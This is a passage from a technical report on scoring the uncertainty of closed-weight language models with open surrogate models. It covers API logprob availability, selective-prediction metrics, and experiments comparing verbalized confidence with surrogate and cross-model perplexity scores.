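# Estimating the uncertainty of closed-weight language models with open surrogate models

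## What closed models hide and how confidence scores are judged

Uncertainty estimation for language models gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be right. Many methods compute this score from the probabilities the model produces as it writes. These methods work poorly for closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives text from a program and sends text back. Many of these services return little or none of the model's internal information. Researchers have therefore used a second model, called the surrogate model, to supply the missing signals for the closed model, called the target model. The surrogate is usually an open model that anyone can download and run.

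*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of when a confidence score matters. A physician asks GPT whether two medications interact and gets a confident reply that is wrong, with nothing in the API's response to indicate the error. The physician can act on the reply or look up the interaction. Looking up every reply would defeat the purpose of asking, so the physician needs a score that is low for the replies worth checking.

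### Four signals of uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, whose probability is called the token probability. APIs that report this value give its natural logarithm, the "logprob", because the probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A logprob of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.90. Some APIs also list the most probable alternatives at each step.

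For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the confidence score, as in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023). Free text is harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "No", "They do not interact" and "No known interaction" divide the probability among them, so each string can look improbable even when the model puts nearly all its probability on the answer they share. Hayes and colleagues identify this as the weakness of token-level methods.

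While a model processes a text, each layer represents each token as a long vector of numbers called a hidden state. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these vectors, can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. Only someone who runs the model can record its hidden states, and providers of closed models do not expose them.

The remaining two signals need only text. Verbalized confidence is the confidence that the target states when the user asks for it. The best prompt that Shrivastava and colleagues found requested an answer together with a score between 0 and 1, and 23 other prompts gave much the same results. The scores are coarse. In those 2023 experiments, GPT-4 stated exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, so the score can't rank those answers against one another. Self-consistency is the agreement among several answers that the user samples from one model to the same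 question. If four of five samples deny that the two medications interact, that answer scores 0.8. Extra samples cost money. Hayes and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy, a related method that groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread, takes five to ten times the computation of a single answer. Self-consistency also gives a high score to an error that the model makes in every sample.

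### What the APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI's API can optionally return each token with its log probability (logprob) and the top alternatives, according to the reference page *Create a model response* as of 10 September 2026, but not every model supports this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model on 3 September 2026, it noted in its *Changelog* that the model does not support logprobs. For the whole GPT-6 family, developers must remove the logprob settings from their requests unless the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none" (OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026). GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

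A user can apparently still get token probabilities from part of the GPT-6 family, but only with reasoning switched off, so the probabilities belong to a different answer from the one the model would have given after reasoning. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reproduced the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and its changelog entry for them does not mention logprobs.

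The reasoning text is also mostly unavailable. OpenAI will return reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which a program can pass back in a later turn of the conversation but cannot read. It also lists a setting for generating a summary of the reasoning.

Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's software call its Claude models. As of 23 October 2026, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprob settings as "Ignored". A request that includes them succeeds but returns no probabilities, so a developer who does not check may not notice. The Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, describes the logprobs field of the response as always empty. These pages cover the layer, not Anthropic's native API, but token probabilities are not among the features for which Anthropic refers developers to the native API (PDF processing, citations, thinking and prompt caching).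 The layer also does not return Claude's reasoning, while the native API offers a summarized version.

Google made logprobs available for Gemini models and then seems to have withdrawn them from newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced on 16 July 2025 that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return logprobs with top alternatives. By late August 2026, the developer J_Kvt was reporting on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor 3.6 Flash returned logprobs on Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply said that the API no longer returns logprobs for "3.X models" and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but it agrees with what the developer observed. Another user's post, *Missing logprobs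 support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, describes a newer Google interface that omits the logprob fields. Other providers, including xAI, set their own terms, so users have to check their current reference pages.

A confidence system that reads the target model's own token probabilities can break when a newer model doesn't expose them. One built on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, for example, would lose its input on the move to Gemini 3.1 Pro. API users can count on getting the text of the answer, a verbalized confidence and repeated samples, and they sometimes also get a summary of the reasoning. Sampling is limited too. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request, so five samples take five requests.

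### Four ways to use a surrogate

Surrogate methods replace the signals that a closed target model hides with signals from a model that the user can inspect. The simplest method asks the surrogate the same question and uses its confidence in its own answer as the score for the target's answer. Another uses the probability that the surrogate assigns to the text of the target's answer. A user can also train a probe on the surrogate's hidden states to predict whether the target's answer is right. Finally, developers can fine-tune the surrogate as a judge, using earlier answers from the target that a grader has marked right or wrong, so that it outputs the probability that a new answer is right.

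### Selective prediction and ranking

All of these scores, like verbalized confidence and self-consistency, give each answer a single number, so the same measures apply to all of them. Each measure needs a test set of answers labeled correct or incorrect, and the labels are only as reliable as the grader. Hayes and colleagues graded 15 of their 20 benchmarks by exact or approximate text matching and the other five with another language model, GPT-5-mini. They counted refusals and empty responses as wrong.

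The physician's problem is selective prediction, which means accepting an answer when its score is high enough and otherwise abstaining or passing the question to a person. Shrivastava and colleagues use the older name, selective classification. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the target model has answered five questions, three of them correctly, and a scoring method has given the answers the scores below.

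| Score | Answer | Coverage if the user stops here | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 20% | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 0.8 | right | 40% | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 60% | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.6 | right | 80% | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 100% | 3/5 = 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the user accepts two answers, both right, and checks three. With a threshold of 0.55, the user accepts four, one of them wrong. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. Researchers comparing methods cannot know this in advance, so they summarize the whole range of thresholds in a single number.

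The coverage-accuracy AUC (area under the curve) is the average selective accuracy over all levels of coverage. Here it is the mean of the last column, (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.60)/5 ≈ 0.80. If the scores were random, the accepted answers would be a random sample of all the answers, so the expected selective accuracy at every coverage, and therefore the expected AUC, would be the target's overall accuracy, 0.60.

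AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Three right and two wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in all but one, where it has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.7. So the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5.

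Verbalized confidence produces many ties. GPT-4, for example, gives half of its answers a score of 0.9, and without a way to separate them, a user can only accept or reject them all together. Shrivastava and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to every score to break ties, and they warn that the coverage-accuracy AUC would otherwise be substantially too low.

### Why a better target raises one measure and not the other

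Suppose a stronger target answers eight questions and gets six right. Two right answers score 0.9, two score 0.8 and two score 0.6, while the two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is again 5/6 and the scores separate right from wrong as well as before. But the coverage-accuracy AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.91 because accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Up to 40% coverage, every accepted answer is right for both targets, and beyond that the stronger target has a larger share of right answers.

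The target model's accuracy also determines the maximum coverage-accuracy AUC. If the accuracy is *a* and every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one, selective accuracy stays at 1 until coverage reaches *a*, then equals *a* divided by the coverage. The average over all coverages of a large test set is *a*(1 − ln *a*). For *a* = 0.60, the AUC ranges from 0.60 with random scores to 0.91 with perfect ones. For *a* = 0.95, it ranges from 0.95 to 0.999, so a one-point difference between two methods can be large relative to that range.

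Coverage-accuracy AUC and AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders, as they do in Shrivastava and colleagues' 2023 results, averaged over twelve question-answering datasets. GPT-4, with verbalized confidence, had an accuracy of 73.5%, a coverage-accuracy AUC of 80.5% and an AUROC of 65.0%. For Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, with answers scored by token probability, the corresponding figures were 58.8%, 73.1% and 73.8%. GPT-4 had the higher coverage-accuracy AUC because more of its answers were right, but Llama 2's scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Coverage-accuracy AUC is still the relevant measure for a user choosing which system to deploy, because it reflects the quality of both the answers and the scores. AUROC is safer for comparing scoring methods on different targets.

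AUROC is also less reliable when the target is very accurate. If the target gets 95% of 200 answers right, the estimate depends on only ten wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues therefore prioritized benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. They tested on 1,953 answers, which gave their method's AUROC of 0.863 a 95% interval of 0.847 to 0.879.

### Calibration is a different property

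Neither measure depends on the size of the scores, only on their order. Halve every score in the five-answer example and both stay the same, although a score of 0.45 now sits on an answer that used to have 0.9. Calibration is the property that the numbers mean what they appear to mean: of the answers scored 0.6, about 60% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from it. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

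ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With the 15 equal-width bins that Hayes and colleagues use, each of the five answers falls into its own bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, and the ECE is 0.38. With a single bin, the average score is 0.70, the accuracy is 0.60, and the ECE is 0.10. Five answers are far too few for a meaningful ECE, but the choice of bins also affects results on small test sets generally.

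Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking the answers at all. Shrivastava and colleagues point out in a footnote that a method is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer the same score, equal to the target's overall accuracy. In the example, that means a score of 0.60 on all five answers. The ECE is zero, but every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores don't help the physician choose which answer to check. For this reason, they put their ECE figures in an appendix and judged methods by the two ranking measures.

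Recalibration can greatly lower a method's ECE without making it much better at ranking answers. Hayes and colleagues took the verbalized confidence of their target models, which had an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610, and recalibrated it by fitting a simple curve on labelled answers so that the scores matched observed accuracy. One type of curve lowered the ECE to 0.034 and left the AUROC at 0.610. Another lowered the ECE to 0.009, with an AUROC of 0.644. Pinocchio, their fine-tuned judge, had a much worse ECE of 0.107 but an AUROC of 0.863. Someone choosing by ECE alone would therefore pick the recalibrated verbalized confidence, which ranks answers only modestly better than chance.

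The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In the example it is 0.19, against 0.24 for the constant score of 0.60. On the test by Hayes and colleagues, Pinocchio had a Brier score of 0.164 and the best-calibrated verbalized confidence had 0.231, so here the Brier score favors the method that ranks better.

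Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the decision. A physician with time to check one answer in ten needs only the ranking, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which answers score lowest. A hospital that lets staff act on any answer with less than a 5% chance of error needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. Given enough labelled answers, recalibration can largely correct inaccurate probabilities, but it does little for a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

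## Using the surrogate's confidence in its own answer

The simplest surrogate method dates from November 2023, when neither GPT-4 nor Claude-v1.3, an early Anthropic model, gave users token probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues collected the target model's answer to each question, then had Llama 2 70B answer the same question. They used the probability Llama 2 assigned to its own answer as the confidence score for the target's answer.

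Llama 2 received the question and the answer options, but not the target's answer. The score therefore depends only on the question and the surrogate. If GPT-4 chooses option B and Claude chooses option C, both answers get the same score, even though at most one of them can be right. The score can still reflect how hard the question is. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the surrogate and the target both spread their probability over several options when a question is hard and concentrate it on one when it is easy. If so, Llama 2 can pick out hard questions that it can't answer itself. A user can compute the score before calling the target and send questions with very low scores straight to a person.

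### The 2023 experiment

The researchers tested the method on twelve multiple-choice question sets. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. MedQA comes from medical licensing exams, and CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA test everyday reasoning. The other eight were subjects from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions: law, business ethics, physics, econometrics, abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security and US foreign policy. They sampled 250 questions from each set, or used the whole test set if it was smaller. The target models were GPT-4, Claude-v1.3, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The last two return token probabilities, so they could also act as surrogates.

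The baseline was verbalized confidence. The researchers tried 24 prompts for eliciting it, which differed in the numerical range, whether they asked for percentages or phrases such as "not sure" and "very sure", whether they let the model reason before scoring, and whether they asked for the confidence in a second message. They chose the prompt that performed closest to the best one for every model, using the same twelve sets as in the comparison. Any bias from this choice would favor verbalized confidence.

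With Llama 2 70B as the surrogate, the averages over the twelve sets, in percent, were as follows.

| Target | Accuracy | Coverage-accuracy AUC, verbalized | Coverage-accuracy AUC, surrogate | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 72.1 | 51.5 | 70.8 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 64.4 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 65.0 | 65.7 |

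The surrogate helped most where the target's own stated confidence was worst. GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence was little better than random scores, which would give a coverage-accuracy AUC equal to the model's accuracy. Its AUC was less than a point higher than that. The best possible AUC for a model with accuracy *a* is *a*(1 − ln *a*), and applying this formula to the average accuracy gives a rough estimate of the possible gain over random scores. GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence achieved about 3% of that gain, and the surrogate achieved about 44%. For GPT-4, the figures were 31% and 38%.

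Much weaker surrogates also worked. Llama 2 13B answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly and text-davinci-003 57.1%, yet probabilities from either gave coverage-accuracy AUCs that matched or beat those from the targets' verbalized confidence. Llama 2 70B Chat, the version tuned for conversation, did about as well as the base model. A surrogate's verbalized confidence can also help. Scoring GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's verbalized confidence raised the AUC by 5.7 points, less than half the gain from Llama 2's probabilities.

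### GPT-4's AUROC hardly moved

GPT-4's coverage-accuracy AUC rose by 1.6 points, but its AUROC rose by only 0.7. The paper's tables disagree by more than half that amount on GPT-4's verbalized AUROC, which is 65.0 in one and 64.6 in another. So there is only very weak evidence that the surrogate separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did.

The two measures can diverge because they penalize errors differently. An error near the top of the ranking lowers selective accuracy at almost every level of coverage, while an error halfway down lowers it only at 50% coverage and above. With *n* answers, an error at a fraction *r* of the way down the ranking lowers the coverage-accuracy AUC by about −ln(*r*)/*n*, which is 4.6/*n* at the top 1% and 0.7/*n* in the middle. The AUROC penalty falls linearly with *r*, so the error at the top 1% lowers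 AUROC only about twice as much as the one in the middle. The surrogate seems to have kept errors away from the very top of GPT-4's ranking without improving the ranking much overall, which is still useful to a user who plans to accept only the most confident answers.

The surrogate beat GPT-4's verbalized confidence on average, but not on every dataset. On coverage-accuracy AUC, it won on nine of the twelve sets and lost on TruthfulQA, computer security and business ethics. On AUROC, it won on eight and lost on TruthfulQA, MedQA, business ethics and chemistry. The clearest loss was on TruthfulQA, where the surrogate's AUC was 86.6, compared with 88.9 for verbalized confidence, and its AUROC was about 54, close to guessing, compared with 66.5.

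These per-set results are noisy. GPT-4 got 209 of the 250 TruthfulQA questions right (83.6%) and 41 wrong. With those counts, a standard formula gives an AUROC near 0.6 a standard error of about 0.05. A drop of 0.12 between two such figures could still be chance, though that would be unlikely. The same noise affects the wins, and a difference of 0.007 in the average is too small to count as a win.

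### Why verbalized confidence lost

The comparison was cleaner for Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-003, because the researchers could read both the token probabilities and the stated confidence of the same model. Llama 2's token probabilities had an AUROC of 73.8%, against 54.8% for its stated confidence. For text-davinci-003 the figures were 71.7% and 50.4%. On most of the sets, text-davinci-003's stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 50.0%, which is what a constant score would produce. So the models' token probabilities contained information about their errors that their stated confidence did not.

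Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, found the same gap in a newer model. They had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, judge the actions of AI agents, and measured its confidence both as a number it stated from 0 to 100 and as the token probability of its verdict. With the same model and prompt content, the token probability had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the stated number on five of six datasets.

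Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the weakness of GPT-4's stated confidence to clustering. GPT-4 stated 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight distinct values across all twelve sets, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 repeats values such as 90% because round numbers are more common in training text. They tried raising the temperature and telling the model "It's ok to be less sure of your answers", but the AUC did not improve because the model's accuracy fell. In an initial analysis, letting the model reason about its confidence before stating it made it more overconfident, because the reasoning often justified its answers incorrectly.

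Clustering can't fully explain GPT-4's AUROC of 0.650. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers share the score 0.9, a quarter of all right-wrong pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC would still be 0.875 if all the other pairs were ordered correctly. Even allowing for its other ties, GPT-4 must also have scored many wrong answers above right ones. The ties still mattered, because using the surrogate only to order answers that GPT-4 had scored equally raised the coverage-accuracy AUC to 83.0, more than the surrogate achieved alone.

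The surrogate's lead also depends on how ties are handled. Shrivastava and colleagues broke ties at random, which gave GPT-4's verbalized confidence an AUC of 80.5. If a user has to accept or reject tied answers together, the AUC falls to 78.8. The surrogate's scores have few ties, so its lead would grow from 1.6 points to about 3.3.

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared five ways of scoring Qwen3-32B's answers on four text-classification datasets. The score based on agreement among repeated samples ranked first when they drew straight lines between the available thresholds, but last when they accepted each group of answers with the same score as a whole. They recommend the second approach because a threshold cannot split a tied group.

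Stated confidence values also clustered on simple tasks. On a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern. This left users few thresholds for rejecting low-confidence answers. Rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but the next available threshold, which gave 98.7%, required rejecting 39.7%.

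### When the two models choose different options

The score is the surrogate's confidence in its own answer, so it can mislead when the target has given a different answer. Suppose a user accepts answers that score at least 0.75, and the models answer four questions as follows.

| Question | Correct option | Target's choice | Surrogate's choice | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | 0.90 | The user accepts a right answer |
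| 2 | C | C | A | 0.35 | The user checks a right answer |
| 3 | A | D | A | 0.85 | The user accepts a wrong answer |
| 4 | A | A | D | 0.85 | The user accepts a right answer |

In question 3 the surrogate was right and gave the target's option a probability of at most 0.15, but the method ignores that probability. If the surrogate's probability *p* for its own choice is accurate and the target chose a different option, the target's chance of being right is at most 1 − *p*. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers that limit from 40% to 10% but raises the score, so the score moves in the wrong direction when the two models disagree.

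Such disagreements were common in the 2023 experiment. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 73.5% and Llama 2 70B had 58.8%, so GPT-4 was right and Llama 2 was wrong on at least 14.7% of the questions. Shrivastava and colleagues report a correlation of 0.39 between the two models' right answers, which implies that only GPT-4 was right on roughly 22% of the questions and only Llama 2 on roughly 7%.

When only one of the two models was right, it was GPT-4 about three times out of four. If the target is much stronger than the surrogate, a disagreement is often the surrogate's mistake, which helps explain why a method that ignores disagreement can work at all. The method goes wrong in the 7% of cases where GPT-4 was wrong and Llama 2 was right. In those cases, the more confident Llama 2 was in the right option, the higher the method scored GPT-4's wrong one.

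On TruthfulQA, the surrogate's confidence may have been only weakly related to the target's. GPT-4 answered 83.6% of the questions correctly and Llama 2 answered 52.4%, the widest gap of any question set. A weaker model may be confident in a popular misconception that a stronger model avoids, and its confidence is then not useful for judging the stronger model's answer. But the method can work despite a wide gap. In physics, GPT-4 was 23 points more accurate than Llama 2, and the surrogate raised the AUROC from 52.2% to 64.8%.

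A score based on the question alone, such as an estimate of its difficulty, is the same for every answer to that question, so it can't rank the right answers above the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues isolated this limit using 397 test questions that some of their seven target models answered correctly and others incorrectly.

### Calibration and the multiple-choice format

The surrogate's scores were also badly calibrated for GPT-4. Their average ECE was 0.242, against 0.164 for GPT-4's stated confidence. On OpenbookQA, the surrogate's ECE was 0.370 and that of stated confidence was 0.038. GPT-4 got 94% of those questions right, so the surrogate's probabilities must have been far too low. This is as expected, since the scores describe how sure a weaker model is of its own answer.

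All twelve sets were multiple choice, which suits the method because the surrogate answers with one letter, and the probability of that letter serves as a measure of its confidence. Free-text answers have no equivalent single number.

Averaging the surrogate's uncertainty over all the tokens it writes may be a poor measure of difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) tested several signals on two sets of competition mathematics problems, comparing each signal from one model with how hard the same problem was for other models. Among problems that the model solved, instability in its answers, semantic entropy and the length of its solution all rose with difficulty. Average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, was much more weakly related to difficulty. A user applying the surrogate method to long answers would therefore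 probably have to sample the surrogate several times.

### Verbalized confidence in newer models

The surrogate beat the stated confidence of models from 2023, but newer models state their confidence better, at least on exam-style questions. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They report an average AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, well above the 0.650 for GPT-4 in 2023. The four open models in the main comparison scored between 0.74 and 0.84.

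Stated confidence still clusters on a few values. GPT-5.2 used 21 of the 101 possible values and gave 95 to 42.1% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17 values and gave 100 to 68.4%. A coarse score can still rank answers well if the lower values fall mainly on wrong answers, but Gemini's figures are hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.79. It was right on 79% of the questions where it stated 100, and on 78% of all questions. On a single set of questions, about two-thirds of its wrong answers would then share the top score, and its AUROC would be at most about 0.57. The figures are averages over three datasets, so the AUROC could be higher, but the datasets would have to differ sharply for it to reach 0.79. GPT-5.2's figures are easier to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.88, although that is close to the highest value they allow.

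*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that some newer models state useful confidence. It put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 76.0% and a Brier score of 0.103. A confidence of 0.76 on every answer would have produced a Brier score of 0.182, so the model's stated confidence distinguished between right and wrong answers. Its stated confidence covered the whole range and rose with accuracy. GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting had a Brier score of 0.117.

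Other models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and stating 25% every time. It gave nearly all of its answers a confidence near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Five of the 15 models did worse than this random baseline. The benchmark may also make the task easier than usual. A quarter of its questions have answers that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model can lower its confidence on these by recognizing the type of question, even if it cannot tell when it has made a calculation mistake.

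Prompts that ask for more caution may also work better than they did in 2023. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, warned models that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue both sides before giving a verdict and a confidence. On a test of whether texts were faithful to their sources, this cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.9% to 3.8% and spread its scores more evenly. The newer models kept nearly all their accuracy under these instructions, while the older ones lost some. The result may not carry over directly to question answering, because the models were judging other texts. Dai and Wang found that asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 made stated confidence slightly more informative in every model they tested.

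On harder tasks, stated confidence is still weak. Its AUROC was only 0.610 in the test by Hayes and colleagues, whose seven targets included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.598 for one closed model's confidence in its own solutions to 139 difficult programming problems, although two other families of models reached 0.66 to 0.77 on a tool-calling test. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), stated confidence was the best method in six of twelve combinations of closed model and dataset, and a hybrid method was best in the other six. These results don't show steady improvement across all tasks. An exam set that mixes easy and hard questions gives a model more chances to rank them correctly than a mostly hard set does.

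### Would the surrogate still win?

On exam-style multiple-choice questions, a surrogate's confidence in its own answer probably no longer predicts correctness better than the best closed models' stated confidence. Llama 2 70B's probabilities ranked GPT-4's answers with an AUROC of 0.657. Even if the true AUROC of GPT-5.2's stated confidence is some way below 0.88, a surrogate would have to do far better than 0.657 to beat it. Open models have improved since 2023, but a stronger surrogate still produces a score that ignores the target's answer. Surrogates are more likely to help with closed models that state their confidence badly, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-3.5 had the same weakness and gained the most from a surrogate.

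Hard tasks leave more room for improvement, but the method did poorly in the most similar recent test. Hayes and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and scored the seven target models' answers by how much these samples agreed. As in the 2023 method, the surrogate answered the questions on its own, and its confidence was used as the score. On 1,376 text-only answers, the AUROC was 0.466 for self-consistency and 0.467 for semantic entropy, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

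This experiment differed from the 2023 one in that the score came from sampling instead of the probability of an option, and the surrogate was far weaker than its targets. The mismatch between models was not the only problem, because results on the hard benchmarks stayed near chance even when the researchers sampled another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to score its own answers. The same methods worked on easy questions with short answers. A small model may be so unreliable on hard reasoning problems that its confidence cannot be used to predict which of them a stronger model will solve.

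A large surrogate close to the target in ability might still work. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested how well five models predicted their own and each other's correctness without any training, and found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own. A model therefore does not necessarily have special access to its own errors, and a good outside predictor could match it. But the 2023 gains for GPT-4 were small even with a surrogate only 15 points less accurate, so anyone using this method on a current model should first compare the surrogate's confidence with the target's stated confidence on the same labeled answers.

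## Scoring the target's answer with the surrogate's token probabilities

The 2023 method gives every answer to a question the same score, because the surrogate never receives the target's answer. In the second method, the surrogate receives the question followed by the target's answer. It computes the probability of each token in the answer given all the text before it, and the user combines these probabilities into one score. Low probabilities suggest that the surrogate would have answered differently. The method needs no extra calls to the target and, because the surrogate generates no text, only one run of the surrogate, called a forward pass.

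### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, defined two scores of this kind. They call the model that writes the answer the generator and the model that reads it the verifier. These are the target and surrogate of this report's terminology, except that all of their models were open. If the answer has *T* tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability that the verifier gives to token *t*, the cross-model perplexity is:

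perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It equals 1 if the verifier was certain of every token and rises as the probabilities fall, so high perplexity counts as evidence of an error. Suppose the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02. Their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.134, so the perplexity is 1/0.134 ≈ 7.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.2.

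Cross-model entropy measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability at each position, whichever token the generator wrote there:

entropy = −(1/*T*) × Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln *p*ₜ(*v*)

The inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The two scores can disagree, as the example shows with three versions of the second token.

| Verifier's probabilities at the second token | Probability of the generator's token | Perplexity of the whole answer | Entropy at the second token |
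|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on one other token | 0.02 | 7.5 | 0.10 |
| Spread evenly over 50 tokens | 0.02 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.80 on the generator's token, 0.20 on one other | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the verifier gives almost all its probability to a different token, yet the entropy is lower than in the third row, where it gives the generator's token the highest probability. Entropy therefore measures only general uncertainty and misses clear contradictions. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the entropy depends only on the question, like the 2023 score.

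### The 2026 experiment

Gorbett and Jana paired seven open models from five families, ranging from 270 million to eight billion parameters: Gemma 3 270M, Qwen2.5 0.5B, a 1B Llama, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA, with up to 2,000 questions in each test. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short free-text answers, and they ran it both with and without a supporting passage. The generator wrote one letter on MMLU, at most eight tokens on TriviaQA, and a worked solution of up to 256 tokens on GSM8K.

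They compared the scores with the entropy and perplexity computed from the generator's own probabilities for the same answer. The table shows the average AUROC over all pairs.

| Question set | Pairs | Generator's own entropy | Generator's own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 14 | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
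| TriviaQA without passage | 15 | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 15 | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity did best on MMLU, where it beat the generator's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. It also beat cross-model entropy there by 0.10. Because MMLU answers are single letters, that difference is roughly the gain from making the score depend on the answer. Averaged over the pairs, the coverage-accuracy AUC was 60.4% for cross-model perplexity and 53.1% for the generator's own entropy.

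Most of the gain came from confident errors. When OLMo was wrong on an MMLU question and Llama 3 8B was right, the average cross-model perplexity was 154 times as high as on questions that both got right. OLMo's own entropy was about the same in both cases, so it didn't help detect these errors.

Cross-model perplexity did worse on TriviaQA, losing to the generator's own entropy in nine of 14 pairs with the passage and in eight of 15 without it. With the passage, four of its five wins came when the generator was Gemma 3 270M, by far the weakest model. The worst case was Qwen2.5 7B scoring Mistral's answers, with an AUROC of 0.42, against 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the verifier had the same gaps in its knowledge as the generator.

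Formatting may also have affected the result. Mistral's own perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.30 on the same answers. A model that always writes its most probable token should rank answers similarly by perplexity and by entropy, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.85 is suspicious. The gap may come from how the answers end or how the software split them into tokens.

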